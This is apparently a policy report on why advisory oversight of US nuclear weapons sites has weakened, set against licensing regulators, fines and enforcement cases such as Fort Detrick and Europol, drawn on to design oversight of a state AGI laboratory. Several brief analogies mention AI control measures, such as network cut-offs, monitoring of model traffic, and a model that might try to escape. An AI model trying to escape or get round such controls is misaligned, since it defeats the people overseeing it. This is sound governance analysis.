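Congress sided with the board in a defence act passed in December 2019. The act limited the Secretary's grounds for refusing the board information and required both the board and the Secretary to report refusals to Congress every six months. It also barred the board from publishing deliberative information that the department had given it, which makes sense only if the board is entitled to receive it. The department rewrote its order in 2020. At Congress's direction, the two agencies signed a memorandum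 of understanding in February 2022 and a supplementary agreement a few months later, covering the board's access to people, meetings and databases.

The same act made the board more fragile. Members could previously stay on after their terms until a successor took office, as the older text in DNFSB (2016) shows. Congress now required them to leave on time unless their departure would leave the board without a quorum. Board officials told GAO that the aim was to replace members who would not work together. The change succeeded, since everyone who sat on the board during the 2018 assessments has left and staff engagement has risen to 70. But the president could now shrink the board by not nominating anyone.

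### The seats empty

The board has not had five confirmed members since 2017. It lost its quorum for the first time in October 2023 and regained it in July 2024, when Patricia Lee joined. It lost its quorum again in January 2025, when the chair, Joyce Connery, left. Only Lee and the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, remained.

Congress had already written an emergency rule for this. For one year after the board loses its quorum, the chair may still issue recommendations and open investigations, provided that the chair notifies Congress and another member agrees. In September 2025 GAO warned that after a year the board would essentially be able to offer only non-binding advice. The Secretary can always reject the board's formal recommendations, but must do so in writing and explain the refusal to Congress. The board would lose the power to require that response, because an ordinary letter from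 the board does not oblige the Secretary to give one.

The board lost its emergency powers sooner than that, when Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025. The emergency rule requires a second member's agreement, and only one member was left. Under the older law, Summers could have stayed until a successor arrived, but that would only have preserved the emergency powers until January.

Before leaving, Summers delegated some of the chair's authority, including the power to demand reports. But only the chair, or a member the chair designates, may sign a subpoena, and it is unclear whether Lee qualifies. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) calls Lee the acting chair, but Lee signs letters as "Board Member". Even a valid subpoena might not help, because a court could decline to settle a dispute between two federal agencies.

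Replacing members takes a long time. Lee and Summers each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A new member's term runs from the date the previous one expired, so Lee was nearly two years into a five-year term when it began in practice. If a seat stays empty for 180 days, the president must nominate someone or explain the delay to a Senate committee, and then again every 90 days. The board has sent the White House a list of possible nominees, according to Shetty, but in November 2026 the Arms Control Association was still criticising the White House for not nominating enough members. Lee's term ends in October 2027, and if nobody has joined by then, the board will have no members.

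### A fire system dropped in Nevada

While the board was shrinking, the Energy Department made a safety decision about a Nevada laboratory called PULSE that shows how little the board can do when its staff cannot get a meeting. PULSE is about 1,000 feet underground, and scientists there detonate high explosives around nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, is expanding the laboratory for larger and more frequent experiments. A fire could set off the explosives and scatter the nuclear material as fine particles, and the site has only portable extinguishers to fight one.

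Since 2012, NNSA had planned to install an automatic system to put out fires. In 2023, a team of its own experts compared the options and recommended a system that sprays a mist of water and nitrogen. The laboratory could have justified going without a system if none would work underground, if there was no fire hazard, or if an urgent national need left no time for one, but the team found that none of these conditions applied.

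In April 2025 NNSA's acting administrator ordered work on the design to stop. The contractor running the site had proposed a second escape route from each experimental area, more fire barriers and places of refuge, which the administrator expected to protect workers. NNSA approved an exemption from its fire rules on 29 September, on condition that the contractor finish further fire modelling to support the exemption by April 2027.

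Lee (2026) told Congress that the board's staff had tried for five months to discuss the plan with NNSA and failed. In a letter after the approval, DNFSB (2025) accepted that the extra exits would make workers safer. But a fire too big for a portable extinguisher would burn until it ran out of fuel, possibly beside an exposed package of explosives. The exemption also cited the risk of suffocation from nitrogen, which the 2023 team had considered and thought manageable with alarms and a delay before the system discharged.

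NNSA may be right about the fire risk, but the board is meant to advise the department before it decides, and here the advice came too late to affect the decision. For example, an AGI laboratory's managers could similarly cancel a planned system for cutting a model off from the network, approve the change themselves and promise to run the supporting tests after the model is in use.

### The memorandum of March 2026

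In January 2026 Lee reported to Congress that the department had not formally refused any request, although several answers were late. By the end of that month, NNSA had refused to let the board's staff back into a regular safety call and had stopped sending them reports from Nevada.

On 10 March two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's clean-up office, sent a memorandum to field managers across the weapons complex. They wrote that the board is an advisory body, that its staff had at times sought more than the law allows, and that the department must protect its deliberations and security. They told managers not to give the board draft standards or internal deliberations. If managers thought a request might fall outside the board's authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and its lawyers. The memorandum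 was to override any existing orders that conflicted with it.

The department is right that the board's authority has limits. The board cannot direct operations, and some buildings on weapons sites are neither nuclear nor used for defence. The department is also legally responsible for safety and security at its sites, including parts that the board never sees. The dispute is over who decides what those limits are. As DNFSB (2026) argued in a letter on 29 April, the statute gives it access to what "the Board considers necessary", and Congress had already rejected the department's position once, after the 2018 order. The board also noted that the memorandum cited the exclusion of weapons safety but left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the board any weapons information it needs.

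The board has a much stronger case on the wording of the statute. The department's best argument is the clause that lets the Secretary refuse people who do not need information for their duties, but that clause concerns individuals. Reading it as a general power to define the board's job would leave little of the promised "unfettered" access, because the operator would decide which requests are legitimate and the inspectors would depend on its consent.

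The board's acting general counsel put these objections to the department's lawyers on 18 March and asked for a meeting. The lawyers had not replied by the end of April. The board said some career officials were also citing its lack of a quorum to explain unanswered requests. In 2025 department officials had told GAO that the board's status did not affect their daily dealings with it. The legal duty to cooperate applies whether or not the board has a quorum, but an official who ignores a board with one member has less to fear.

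### Eight refusals and a paused review

On 10 July 2026 the board reported eight explicit refusals to Congress and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

| What the board asked for | What NNSA did |
|---|---|
| A place on NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | Refused, because the call was for its own staff and contractors; supplied the slides |
| Safety and engineering reports from its Nevada office | Supplied them with passages removed |
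| A schedule of work on Nevada's safety documents | Supplied it with passages removed |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant in Tennessee | Refused, because they contained deliberative information |
| A place at meetings that plan upgrades to buildings and equipment | Refused, because the talks were preliminary and mostly about other kinds of facility |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex | Refused, because they were for internal use |
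| A place at meetings that plan nuclear experiments in Nevada | Refused after an internal review |
| The schedule of those experiments | Refused, because it went beyond the board's mission |

Most of these requests would have given the board's staff early warning of problems rather than proof of a breach, and none of the refusals shut an inspector out of a building. The Pantex reviews matter more because NNSA permanently excused two projects there from basic nuclear safety requirements, then refused to show the board the analysis behind its decision. An AGI laboratory would be doing the same if it exempted a model from its safety case and kept the reasons to itself.

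The best-known dispute, which is not among the eight, concerns the electrical testers that Pantex workers use on nuclear explosives. The board's staff were reviewing the testers because stray current from one could be dangerous. They had held two sets of meetings and asked for 33 documents. On 11 March, the day after the memorandum, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. By July it had not announced an answer. The board calls this a "constructive" denial, meaning the delay has had the effect of a refusal.

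The department also missed deadlines for reports that the statute requires. One was the 2026 report on the Savannah River tritium facilities, which the board had demanded after the Secretary rejected its recommendation. Another was a report on Pantex, where the board had investigated workers' allegations about how the plant checks the quality of safety components and found 19 possible improvements.

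The Department of Energy's account to Congress is much more favourable. It says it gave the board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests in the 2025 financial year, took part in 12 meetings or briefings and completed 13 of the reports the board had required. These figures suggest that ordinary cooperation continued well after the board lost its quorum. But that financial year ended in September 2025, before the explicit refusals began, and a count of documents does not show whether the withheld ones were important.

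### Project Velocity

While the department was restricting the board's access, it was also rewriting the rules that the board is meant to review. In October 2025 it launched Project Velocity, a review of about 80 of its orders on safety, construction and oversight. By August 2026 it had renamed the effort the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative and revised or cancelled about 58 directives in a first phase, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026).

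The laboratories' directors have wanted something like this for years. Wilden reports in *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform* that they say rules written after particular accidents pile up and become politically hard to remove. They want to remove duplicate reviews and rely more on commercial construction standards. Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, said the world was more dangerous than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis and that the agency now had to focus on producing weapons. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, warned his own side that if the laboratories failed to protect workers and the public, a later administration could bring the old rules back.

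Fewer rules could also make workers safer if paperwork is holding up the replacement of decrepit buildings. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright complained that regulations had delayed important work at sites where some buildings date from the Manhattan Project. But the department may not use faster construction to improve safety. According to Shetty, the board concluded in October 2025 that the department was putting new capabilities at the Los Alamos plutonium facility ahead of overdue safety work, including fire protection.

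The Arms Control Association thinks the project's purpose is to weaken safety rules and oversight. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is true, partly because the department stopped using its established system for commenting on draft directives, which had let both the board and the department's own safety experts object. In January 2026 the department dropped the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". The board had asked to see the Secretary's memorandum on the subject by 6 January and still did not have it in July. *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026) reports that journalists had obtained an internal memo on the change by mid-January.

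The change in direction has stalled one of the board's recommendations. In 2020 the board advised the department to strengthen its nuclear safety requirements, which it thought too vague to guarantee adequate protection. The department accepted and drew up a plan with 17 milestones, 11 of which it had completed by the autumn of 2024. The most important item was a new nuclear safety order, which experts from industry, the department and the board helped draft. It was due that December. The department moved the deadline to March 2025, then said it could not name a date until it understood the effects of internal changes under way. The order was still outstanding in July 2026, so the recommendation had stalled without the Secretary having to reject it.

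The department says several layers of internal oversight protect its workers and the public, but some of those layers are short-staffed. Officials in its clean-up office told GAO in December 2025 that 59 posts considered especially important to safety were vacant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026).

The board's staff are still working, and in September 2026 they reported that a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico had narrowly avoided two accidents in August (ExchangeMonitor, *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says*, 2026). Access to the Nevada site was still restricted in late November. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board had been denied information including unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases.

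### What an empty board costs the operator

Because the board can only recommend, the operator may carry on unless it chooses to stop. Under the statute, neither an action of the board nor "a failure to act" may delay the construction of new buildings. If the board's seats are empty, the department continues production with fewer letters to answer and no new recommendations to reject. The president, who wants the weapons and also chooses the board's members, has little reason to fill vacancies quickly.

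Licensing would reverse this incentive. If the department needed the board's approval to start an experiment, it could not start one while the board lacked a quorum, so it would be the first to demand new members. Other regulators have similar power at the same sites. On 4 December 2026, New Mexico's environment department moved to revoke a permit for storing hazardous waste at the nuclear waste repository, according to Montoya Bryan in *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab*. Because the repository needs the permit, the state does not depend on the Energy Secretary accepting its advice.

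Licensing could hold up harmless or urgent work when seats are empty, and a frustrated president might fill them with compliant members or ask Congress for an exemption, as the supporters of the Tellico Dam did. But other people could see and oppose either step, whereas letting a term expire requires no action.

The board has had problems even with a quorum. In 2018, when it still had one, the department tried to restrict its access, and Congress forced the department to retreat. The board's influence has always depended on someone more powerful being willing to support it, and an AGI laboratory's enforcer would need the same support if it could only advise. A proposal to copy the board for a US AGI project already exists. Anyone who copies it could at least let members stay until their successors arrive, and bar the laboratory from granting itself exemptions while the board lacks a quorum.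 The second rule would give an advisory board a limited licensing power, and give the laboratory's managers a reason to want its seats filled.

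## The plan to put US nuclear laboratories under an outside licensing regulator

In the 1990s the Energy Department proposed to stop regulating its own laboratories and weapons plants and to place them under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors and can refuse them permission to operate. The department dropped the idea after six years of studies and trial inspections, most of which favoured the change.

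### From "self-regulation has failed" to a trial run

The department's exemption from outside safety regulators dated from 1946, when the government had a monopoly on nuclear science. By the 1990s the exemption covered most of the department's 3,500 nuclear facilities. GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) found that the department was the only federal agency whose facilities were essentially exempt from both the NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects ordinary workplaces.

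Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced in 1993 that her department would seek outside regulation of worker safety. The next year, four House members sponsored a bill that would have required a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licence for every new nuclear weapons or research facility the department built. The bill never came to a vote, but O'Leary responded by appointing a 25-member advisory committee led by John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of OSHA.

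The committee reported in December 1995 that the department had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny. It called the contamination at the department's sites and the cost of cleaning them up "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". The committee wanted either the NRC or a restructured nuclear weapons safety board to regulate the facilities, with OSHA protecting the workers. But it would have left the department in control of some of the most dangerous and secret work, including nuclear explosive safety and, at first, security.

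At first the department accepted the verdict. Grumbly (1996), writing as acting under secretary, told the safety board's chairman that a task force would draw up a detailed plan for the move. In December 1996 the task force recommended a ten-year transition, with legislation in place by the end of 1998. It estimated that regulation would cost $50–60 million a year if the NRC and the safety board shared the job, and $150–200 million if the NRC did it alone. O'Leary endorsed giving the job to the NRC alone, which would have abolished the board.

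The department never sent Congress a bill. O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, decided to run pilot projects first, which officials described to GAO as a "more business-like" approach. In January 1998, a senior OSHA official concluded that the department might no longer support outside regulation.

### What the inspectors found

In the pilots, the NRC assessed each facility against the standards it would apply to a licensee but had no power to enforce them. According to NRC (1999), the pilots ran from October 1997 to January 1999 and covered the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and a fuel storage basin at the Savannah River Site. OSHA separately inspected Berkeley and Oak Ridge. It had tried a similar exercise at the Argonne laboratory in Illinois in 1996.

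The NRC found that it could license the Berkeley and Oak Ridge facilities immediately. The basin at Savannah River needed some changes first, though none was urgent. OSHA found more problems, recording 75 violations at Oak Ridge. It classed 54 of them as serious and said two needed immediate correction. Its simulated fines came to $75,000 at Oak Ridge and $58,000 at Berkeley. OSHA officials said they would expect similar results at private sites of the same size.

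These results are encouraging, but the pilot sites were easy to regulate. GAO had warned during the pilots that none of the three contained a reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination, the hazards that had prompted the call for outside regulation. The NRC thought regulating Berkeley would take about a fifth of one employee's time. The department had no plans to include Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia, its three largest laboratories, which all do weapons work. The pilots therefore showed that an outside regulator could handle an ordinary research laboratory, but a state AGI laboratory would have more in common with the sites the department left out.

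The two agencies also disagreed about the cost. The department estimated its one-time transition costs at $7–23 million for the three sites, plus $2–4 million a year for inspections, and warned that Berkeley alone might cost another $75 million. The NRC estimated about $2 million for its own transition and less than $1 million for inspections.

Jones (1999), in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, told Congress that in GAO's view the department's figures "appear inflated". They included $75 million to dismantle two disused particle accelerators at Berkeley, work the laboratory had always intended to do. That estimate came from a 1992 report, and laboratory staff had since told the department that the job would cost about half as much. The department also counted $4 million for radiation alarms at Oak Ridge, although the NRC had said it would probably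 waive the requirement for them.

### Why the department changed its mind

In September 1998, the department was still telling GAO that it would propose legislation covering some of its energy research laboratories. On 19 February 1999, a new secretary, Bill Richardson, told a Senate subcommittee that it would not. He wrote that many of the expected benefits "have not been demonstrated" and seemed smaller than the costs. He also cited unresolved questions about licensing and about how far the department could upgrade old buildings. The department offered instead to improve its internal management. According to Michaels (1999), it would establish and check a new safety management system at every site by September 2000 and set up a safety council under the deputy secretary.

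The most detailed case against outside regulation came from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998). It argued that licensing invites hearings, appeals and lawsuits, which opponents of nuclear weapons could use to cripple the weapons programme. It cited a uranium enrichment company in Louisiana whose licence application had failed after several years of hearings. The Board also argued that a regulator with no stake in the programme's success could end up overruling the president and Congress on national security, and that fines would only take money from safety work.

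The board had an obvious interest in opposing the plan the department had endorsed, which would have abolished the board. But it had also opposed NRC licensing in 1994, before that plan existed, and its worry about delay was reasonable. Its confidence that advice was enough looks less justified now. In 1998 the board wrote that no secretary had ever rejected one of its recommendations, and it had told Congress that it needed no further powers. Both statements depended on the department continuing to cooperate.

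*External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (Dicus, 1999) gives the NRC's view that outside regulation would end the conflict of interest in self-regulation, hold the department and its contractors to one stable set of standards, and let the public see more of the process. The NRC said it was not seeking the extra work and would need money and people to do it, because its staff was the smallest in 20 years. It also accepted that its rules on closing old sites might not suit the department's buried waste.

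GAO sided with the NRC. It thought the pilots and years of earlier studies gave Congress enough information to decide, at least for facilities like those in the pilots. In 2001, legislators told the department to plan how to transfer regulation of its ten science laboratories to the NRC and OSHA. The department responded in July 2002 with a plan for further study. Jones (2002), in *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories*, told Congress that the remaining question was how to make the change.

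By then, every laboratory contractor GAO interviewed also supported outside regulation, provided the department cut back its own oversight. They thought this would let them reduce their safety and environmental staff by up to 30%. An operator may well prefer one demanding regulator with stable rules to a supervising department that keeps checking everything. The main resistance came from the department, which stood to lose control.

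### Needing a yes

Under a licensing regulator, a breakdown in talks hurts the department instead of the regulator. If the department had needed a licence amendment to drop the fire system in its Nevada laboratory, the five months that the safety board went without a meeting would have delayed the department's own project, and department officials would have been the ones asking to meet.

Licensing also puts the burden of producing evidence on the operator, which has to show that an activity is safe, whereas an adviser has to find a problem and persuade the operator that it matters. Missing tests or withheld documents therefore count against a licence application. For an AGI laboratory, the application would be the safety case, and the regulator could attach conditions to its approval, such as a limit on the model's internet access.

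Licensing would also make a federal regulator less dependent on the courts when it oversees a federal laboratory. Federal agencies may be unable to sue each other, but a regulator can refuse a licence without suing. Someone would still have to stop the laboratory if it went ahead without one.

By 1999 the NRC was already licensing, certifying or reviewing more than 20 of the department's projects. That year it licensed the department to store debris from the damaged Three Mile Island reactor in Idaho. It later inspected construction of a plutonium fuel plant at Savannah River, and its final report recorded two violations, according to the campaign group SRS Watch in *NRC Issues Final Inspection Report for MOX Plant Construction with Two Violations* (2019).

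Licensing causes delay, as the board argued in 1998, and delay would matter greatly to a government racing a rival to AGI. A legislature could reduce the delay by restricting hearings to people with clearances, though the public would then see much less of the process. It could also let the regulator approve a testing plan once and allow training to continue while the results stayed within agreed limits, so that the laboratory would not have to apply again for every version of a model.

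If the law treated silence as approval after 60 days, a commission with no members would approve everything, which would defeat the purpose of licensing. Waivers carry a milder version of the same risk, because rules that a regulator waives whenever the operator is in a hurry are little more than advice. The NRC advertised its flexibility during the pilots, and in July 1999 it gave two uranium enrichment plants an extra year to meet earthquake standards, which may have been sensible.

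### Fining the contractor instead

The department kept self-regulation and relied partly on fines. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government covers its nuclear contractors' liability for accidents, which largely protects them from victims' claims. A 1988 amendment let the Energy Secretary fine those contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* sets the maximum at $100,000 per violation, before adjustments for inflation, and counts each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation.

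The department began using this power in 1996. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1999) counted 33 enforcement actions and just over $1.8 million in penalties by the end of 1998, an average of about $55,000 each. The department's 23 laboratories alone had a combined budget of about $7.5 billion a year. The department also could not issue fines for many failings, because it had issued enforceable rules in only two of the 11 safety areas it had planned to cover.

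About $600,000 of the $1.8 million went unpaid because the law exempted some non-profit contractors. The regulation reproduced by FindLaw lists the exempt operators, including the University of California for Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley. The university therefore paid nothing, although it ran two of the three main weapons laboratories. The list also included a company, AT&T, for Sandia, but AT&T had stopped running that laboratory before the fines began.

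In March 1999 the department asked Congress to extend the exemption from fines to every non-profit contractor. It argued that non-profits would not put their assets at risk, that it could secure compliance through its contracts, and that other regulators treated non-profits similarly. GAO replied that these contractors now earned fees that could cover fines, that the department had not used its contracts effectively to enforce safety, and that other regulators did collect fines from non-profits. Congress ended the exemption for contracts signed from August 2005 onwards, but a non-profit's fines in any year still may not exceed the fees it earns from the department that year.

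The system is still in use, but it is slow. NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2023) concerned events at the Los Alamos plutonium facility between February and July 2021. NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2026), issued under separate worker safety rules, came a year after a worker at Savannah River lost a thumb. In November, Occupational Health & Safety (2026) reported another notice, over an experiment at Sandia that gave a small group of workers unplanned doses of radiation.

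Fining a contractor solves part of the problem of fining the state, because the contractor has its own money and reputation and may want to win other contracts. But only the contractor is at risk, and this is still self-regulation because the department decides whether to investigate and the secretary may reduce or cancel any penalty.

The department faces no fines for its own mistakes. If it sets an impossible deadline or refuses to pay for a safety system, it can fine the contractor for the result. If it grants an exemption, as it did for the fire system in Nevada, there may be no breach to punish. A laboratory staffed by civil servants would have no contractor to fine.

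A state government can penalise the department directly, and the money then leaves the federal government. ENR's *New Mexico Fines DOE Los Alamos Nuclear Complex $16M* reports that New Mexico imposed a $16 million penalty on the department over delays in cleaning up waste at Los Alamos. That is nearly nine times what the department charged all its contractors in the first three years of its own enforcement programme.

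### A regulator the president can dismiss

The 1990s plan assumed that the NRC was independent of the president. Its members serve fixed terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That assumption no longer holds. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant draft regulations for White House review. In June 2025 he dismissed NRC member Christopher Hanson, having already dismissed several inspectors general.

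The Supreme Court largely endorsed this view of presidential power on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection laws. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent for protecting members of such commissions from removal. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises some of it must be removable at will.

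The ruling concerned one commission, but dozens of others have similar protections against removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove their members at will. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AGI regulator would have no such history. The Court voted five to four to let one Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, stay in office while her lawsuit continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). It did not decide whether Congress can still protect some specialised courts or lower-ranking officials appointed by department heads.

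The Court did not fully define executive power either, though it said that an agency exercises it when carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties. An enforcer that dealt only with a laboratory staffed by civil servants could argue that no private party was involved. This argument would probably fail, because if the president must control all executive power, that should include one federal agency's orders to another. If a contractor ran the laboratory, the enforcer could not make the argument at all.

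Before *Slaughter*, the Court had accepted protection from removal for members of expert boards without substantial executive power. If any of that exception survives, it would help a board that only gives advice. The power to forbid a training run is the sort that now seems to require an official the president can remove. Congress may therefore have to choose between an adviser protected from removal and a licensing regulator whom the president can fire.

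### What Congress can still do

The licensing regulator is probably the better choice, because the president could not obtain a licence just by dismissing its members. Congress could require a quorum for every approval. If the president dismissed too many members, approvals would stop until the Senate confirmed replacements, and the Senate could insist on qualified nominees.

Congress could also require more than a simple majority, so that approval needed at least one vote from the party out of power. The required majority would have to be a share of all seats, including empty ones, or a president could dismiss the opposing members and let the rest vote. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can leave an agency slow or unable to act. Under licensing, the laboratory could not go ahead with anything that needed approval until the agency acted. This makes the rule attractive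 but also dangerous, because a deadlock could block a safety improvement.

Funding gives Congress another means of control. In 1999 the NRC wanted Congress to fund its work on the department's sites directly and then recover the cost through fees on the licensee. An AGI regulator funded this way would not depend on the laboratory's department for its budget. Congress could also forbid the laboratory to spend money on any unlicensed activity. But a clause in a later spending bill can undo almost any restriction, as happened with the Tellico Dam.

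Reporting duties are easier to impose but weaker. Congress could require the regulator to report every approval, waiver and dismissal, with reasons, to committees whose members may read classified information. The Energy Department has already missed legal deadlines for safety reports, so the duty would work better if a licence lapsed when a report did not arrive on time.

A president cannot dismiss state officials, so Congress could let the host state license some of the laboratory's activities, much as New Mexico already issues waste permits to the Energy Department. But few states could judge a frontier model's safety case, and each inspector would need federal clearance.

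These measures are easier to enact before the laboratory exists. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, pointed out that a president would probably veto a law taking powers from agencies he now controls, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. A president who wants money to build an AGI laboratory has more reason to accept a licensing rule in the same bill.

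### Britain's licensed weapons laboratory

Britain adopted the kind of outside regulation that the Energy Department decided against. Jones told Congress in 2002 that Britain had transferred its two nuclear weapons research facilities to private contractors and then, within two years, moved much of their oversight to outside safety regulators. British officials told GAO that safety and public credibility had improved and that workers felt freer to raise concerns. The officials were judging their own reform, but they had tried it at weapons sites, which the American pilot projects had avoided. France also used outside regulators for part of its nuclear weapons research.

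The Office for Nuclear Regulation now licenses the sites of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads. The government took AWE back into public ownership in 2021 but kept it as a company, which still needs its licences. This arrangement is the closest existing model for licensing a state-owned AGI laboratory. Keeping the laboratory in a separate company gives the regulator a licensee even when the state owns every share.

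A regulator's independence is protected differently in a parliamentary system. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for limiting a minister's power to dismiss a regulator, so a ruling like *Slaughter* could not happen there. But the government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and can change the Act. No separately elected president can veto the change, and no equivalent of the US Senate has to confirm the regulator's members. A British government that wanted to free its AGI laboratory from licensing could therefore change the law more easily than an American president could, though it would have to seek the change in public.

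## Two regulators that ordered a government body to stop

In July 2019 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal health agency, halted research on dangerous pathogens at an Army laboratory. The Army's researchers stopped work for months, until the CDC was satisfied. In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy law on the European Union's own institutions, ordered the EU's police agency, Europol, to erase data about people with no established link to crime. Europol never had to comply in full, because EU lawmakers changed the law first.

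### Registration, inspection and suspension

CDC acted through the Federal Select Agent Program, which its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs with the Agriculture Department. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the government considers especially dangerous, such as Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. More than 200 American laboratories study hazardous pathogens of this kind, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017).

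A laboratory must be registered with the programme before it may hold a select agent, so registration is in effect a licence to work with these pathogens. Federal laboratories need it as well as universities and companies. A registration lasts three years at most, and inspectors visit to check safety, security and training.

The Federal Select Agent Program's two heaviest penalties are suspending and revoking a laboratory's registration. Its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* allows suspension if a breach presents an "imminent danger" to people, animals or plants, or to the security of the pathogens. The programme sends a cease-and-desist letter, and the laboratory must stop all its work with select agents, including projects in which inspectors found nothing wrong. The laboratory may keep its samples in secure storage. The programme can revoke the registration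 if the laboratory proves unwilling or unable to meet the rules and is therefore a threat to safety.

### Eight months at Fort Detrick

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases works on vaccines and treatments at Fort Detrick, in the middle of Frederick, Maryland. In May 2018, a storm flooded the steam plant that sterilised its wastewater, and the institute switched to treating the water with chemicals. A spokeswoman told Army Times (2019) that the new system required many changes to the laboratory's infrastructure, procedures and working practices.

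Emails that CDC later released show the institute's staff scheduling an inspection in March 2019 with CDC and the Army's inspector general. After another inspection in June, CDC concluded that the wastewater system did not meet the programme's standards. Maryland Matters reported that workers in the high-containment laboratories also lacked periodic recertification training and that staff had failed to follow local procedures. According to The Independent, mechanical failures in the new wastewater system had caused leaks, which stayed inside the laboratory.

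CDC suspended the institute's registration on 18 July. Researchers had to stop work on plague, tularemia (a rare bacterial disease) and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, but could continue projects that did not involve select agents.

Hardly anyone outside the government knew about the suspension for the first few weeks. According to Military Times (2019), Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland complained to the Army that he had learned of it from the press. He also asked whether anyone had been exposed to a pathogen and how the halt would affect the institute's research. CDC declined to give its reasons, citing national security. ABC7, a local television station, later obtained CDC documents listing the violations, some of which inspectors had labelled "serious".

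The U.S. Army says that employees, the public and the environment were never at risk, and that nobody detected infectious agents outside the containment areas. If the programme applied its "imminent danger" test as written, that account is hard to reconcile with a suspension. CDC most likely treated the failure of a safeguard as a danger in itself, without waiting for a pathogen to escape. An enforcer at an AGI laboratory would need to be able to do the same. For example, if the system for monitoring a model's network traffic stopped working, the enforcer would need to be able to halt the model's use without proving that the model would have tried to escape.

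CDC let some of the work resume in November 2019. After another site visit, it restored the full registration in a letter dated 27 March 2020, a little over eight months after the suspension. By then the coronavirus pandemic had reached the United States and the institute was working on the virus. That may have given CDC a reason to hurry, although it had begun lifting the suspension before anyone had identified the virus.

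### A regulator with laboratories of its own

CDC was regulating another department's laboratory at Fort Detrick. The programme has a worse record with laboratories that belong to HHS and the Agriculture Department, the two departments that run it. In 2017 GAO found that the programme did not fully meet all the key elements of effective oversight, which include independence. GAO made 11 recommendations, including that the programme assess the risks created by its own structure and direct its reviews at the most dangerous activities.

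Researchers often kill a pathogen before studying it under lighter precautions, and accidents happen when some of it survives. An earlier GAO report found that the programme referred such incidents at various laboratories for further investigation and possible penalties, but did not refer two that occurred at HHS in 2014. GAO blamed the lack of consistent written criteria for handling these incidents, so the cause may have been confusion rather than favouritism. Two cases are too few to show which it was, but this is the pattern to expect when officials have to report their own department, so an AGI enforcer should probably not belong to the department that owns the laboratory.

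The law behind the programme also allows fines of up to $500,000, before adjustments for inflation, for organisations, including federal bodies. It is unclear whether the government has ever fined a federal laboratory under it. A fine of that size would probably have mattered little to the Army. Losing eight months of research hurt the institute, and its managers could limit that loss only by fixing the problems.

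### The order to Europol

Europol collects and analyses data that national police forces send it. EU law allows it to keep personal data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, witnesses and victims. *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol* (Riehle, 2022) explains that police forces were sending Europol datasets so large that nobody had sorted the people in them into these categories. Europol therefore held information about people without knowing whether they were connected to a crime.

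The EDPS opened an inquiry in April 2019. In September 2020 it admonished Europol for storing the data. Europol took some measures, but the EDPS judged that they fell short (EDPS, 2022). On 3 January 2022 the EDPS notified Europol of a binding order. Europol had six months to sort new data and then had to erase whatever it could not link to crime. It had a year to deal with the data it already held. Its databases contained at least four petabytes (four million gigabytes), according to a Guardian figure repeated by Privacy-Web, but the order did not cover all of this.

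Ylva Johansson, the EU commissioner responsible for policing, immediately responded that the potential risk from the decision was "huge". Europol said the order would affect its ability to analyse large datasets for national police forces, according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). The objection is serious because an investigator who seizes the servers of a criminal messaging service may need years to work out which users were criminals, and may not know at the start which records will matter. But the same reasoning would justify keeping almost any data about anyone for as long as an investigation might last.

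### The law changes before the deadline

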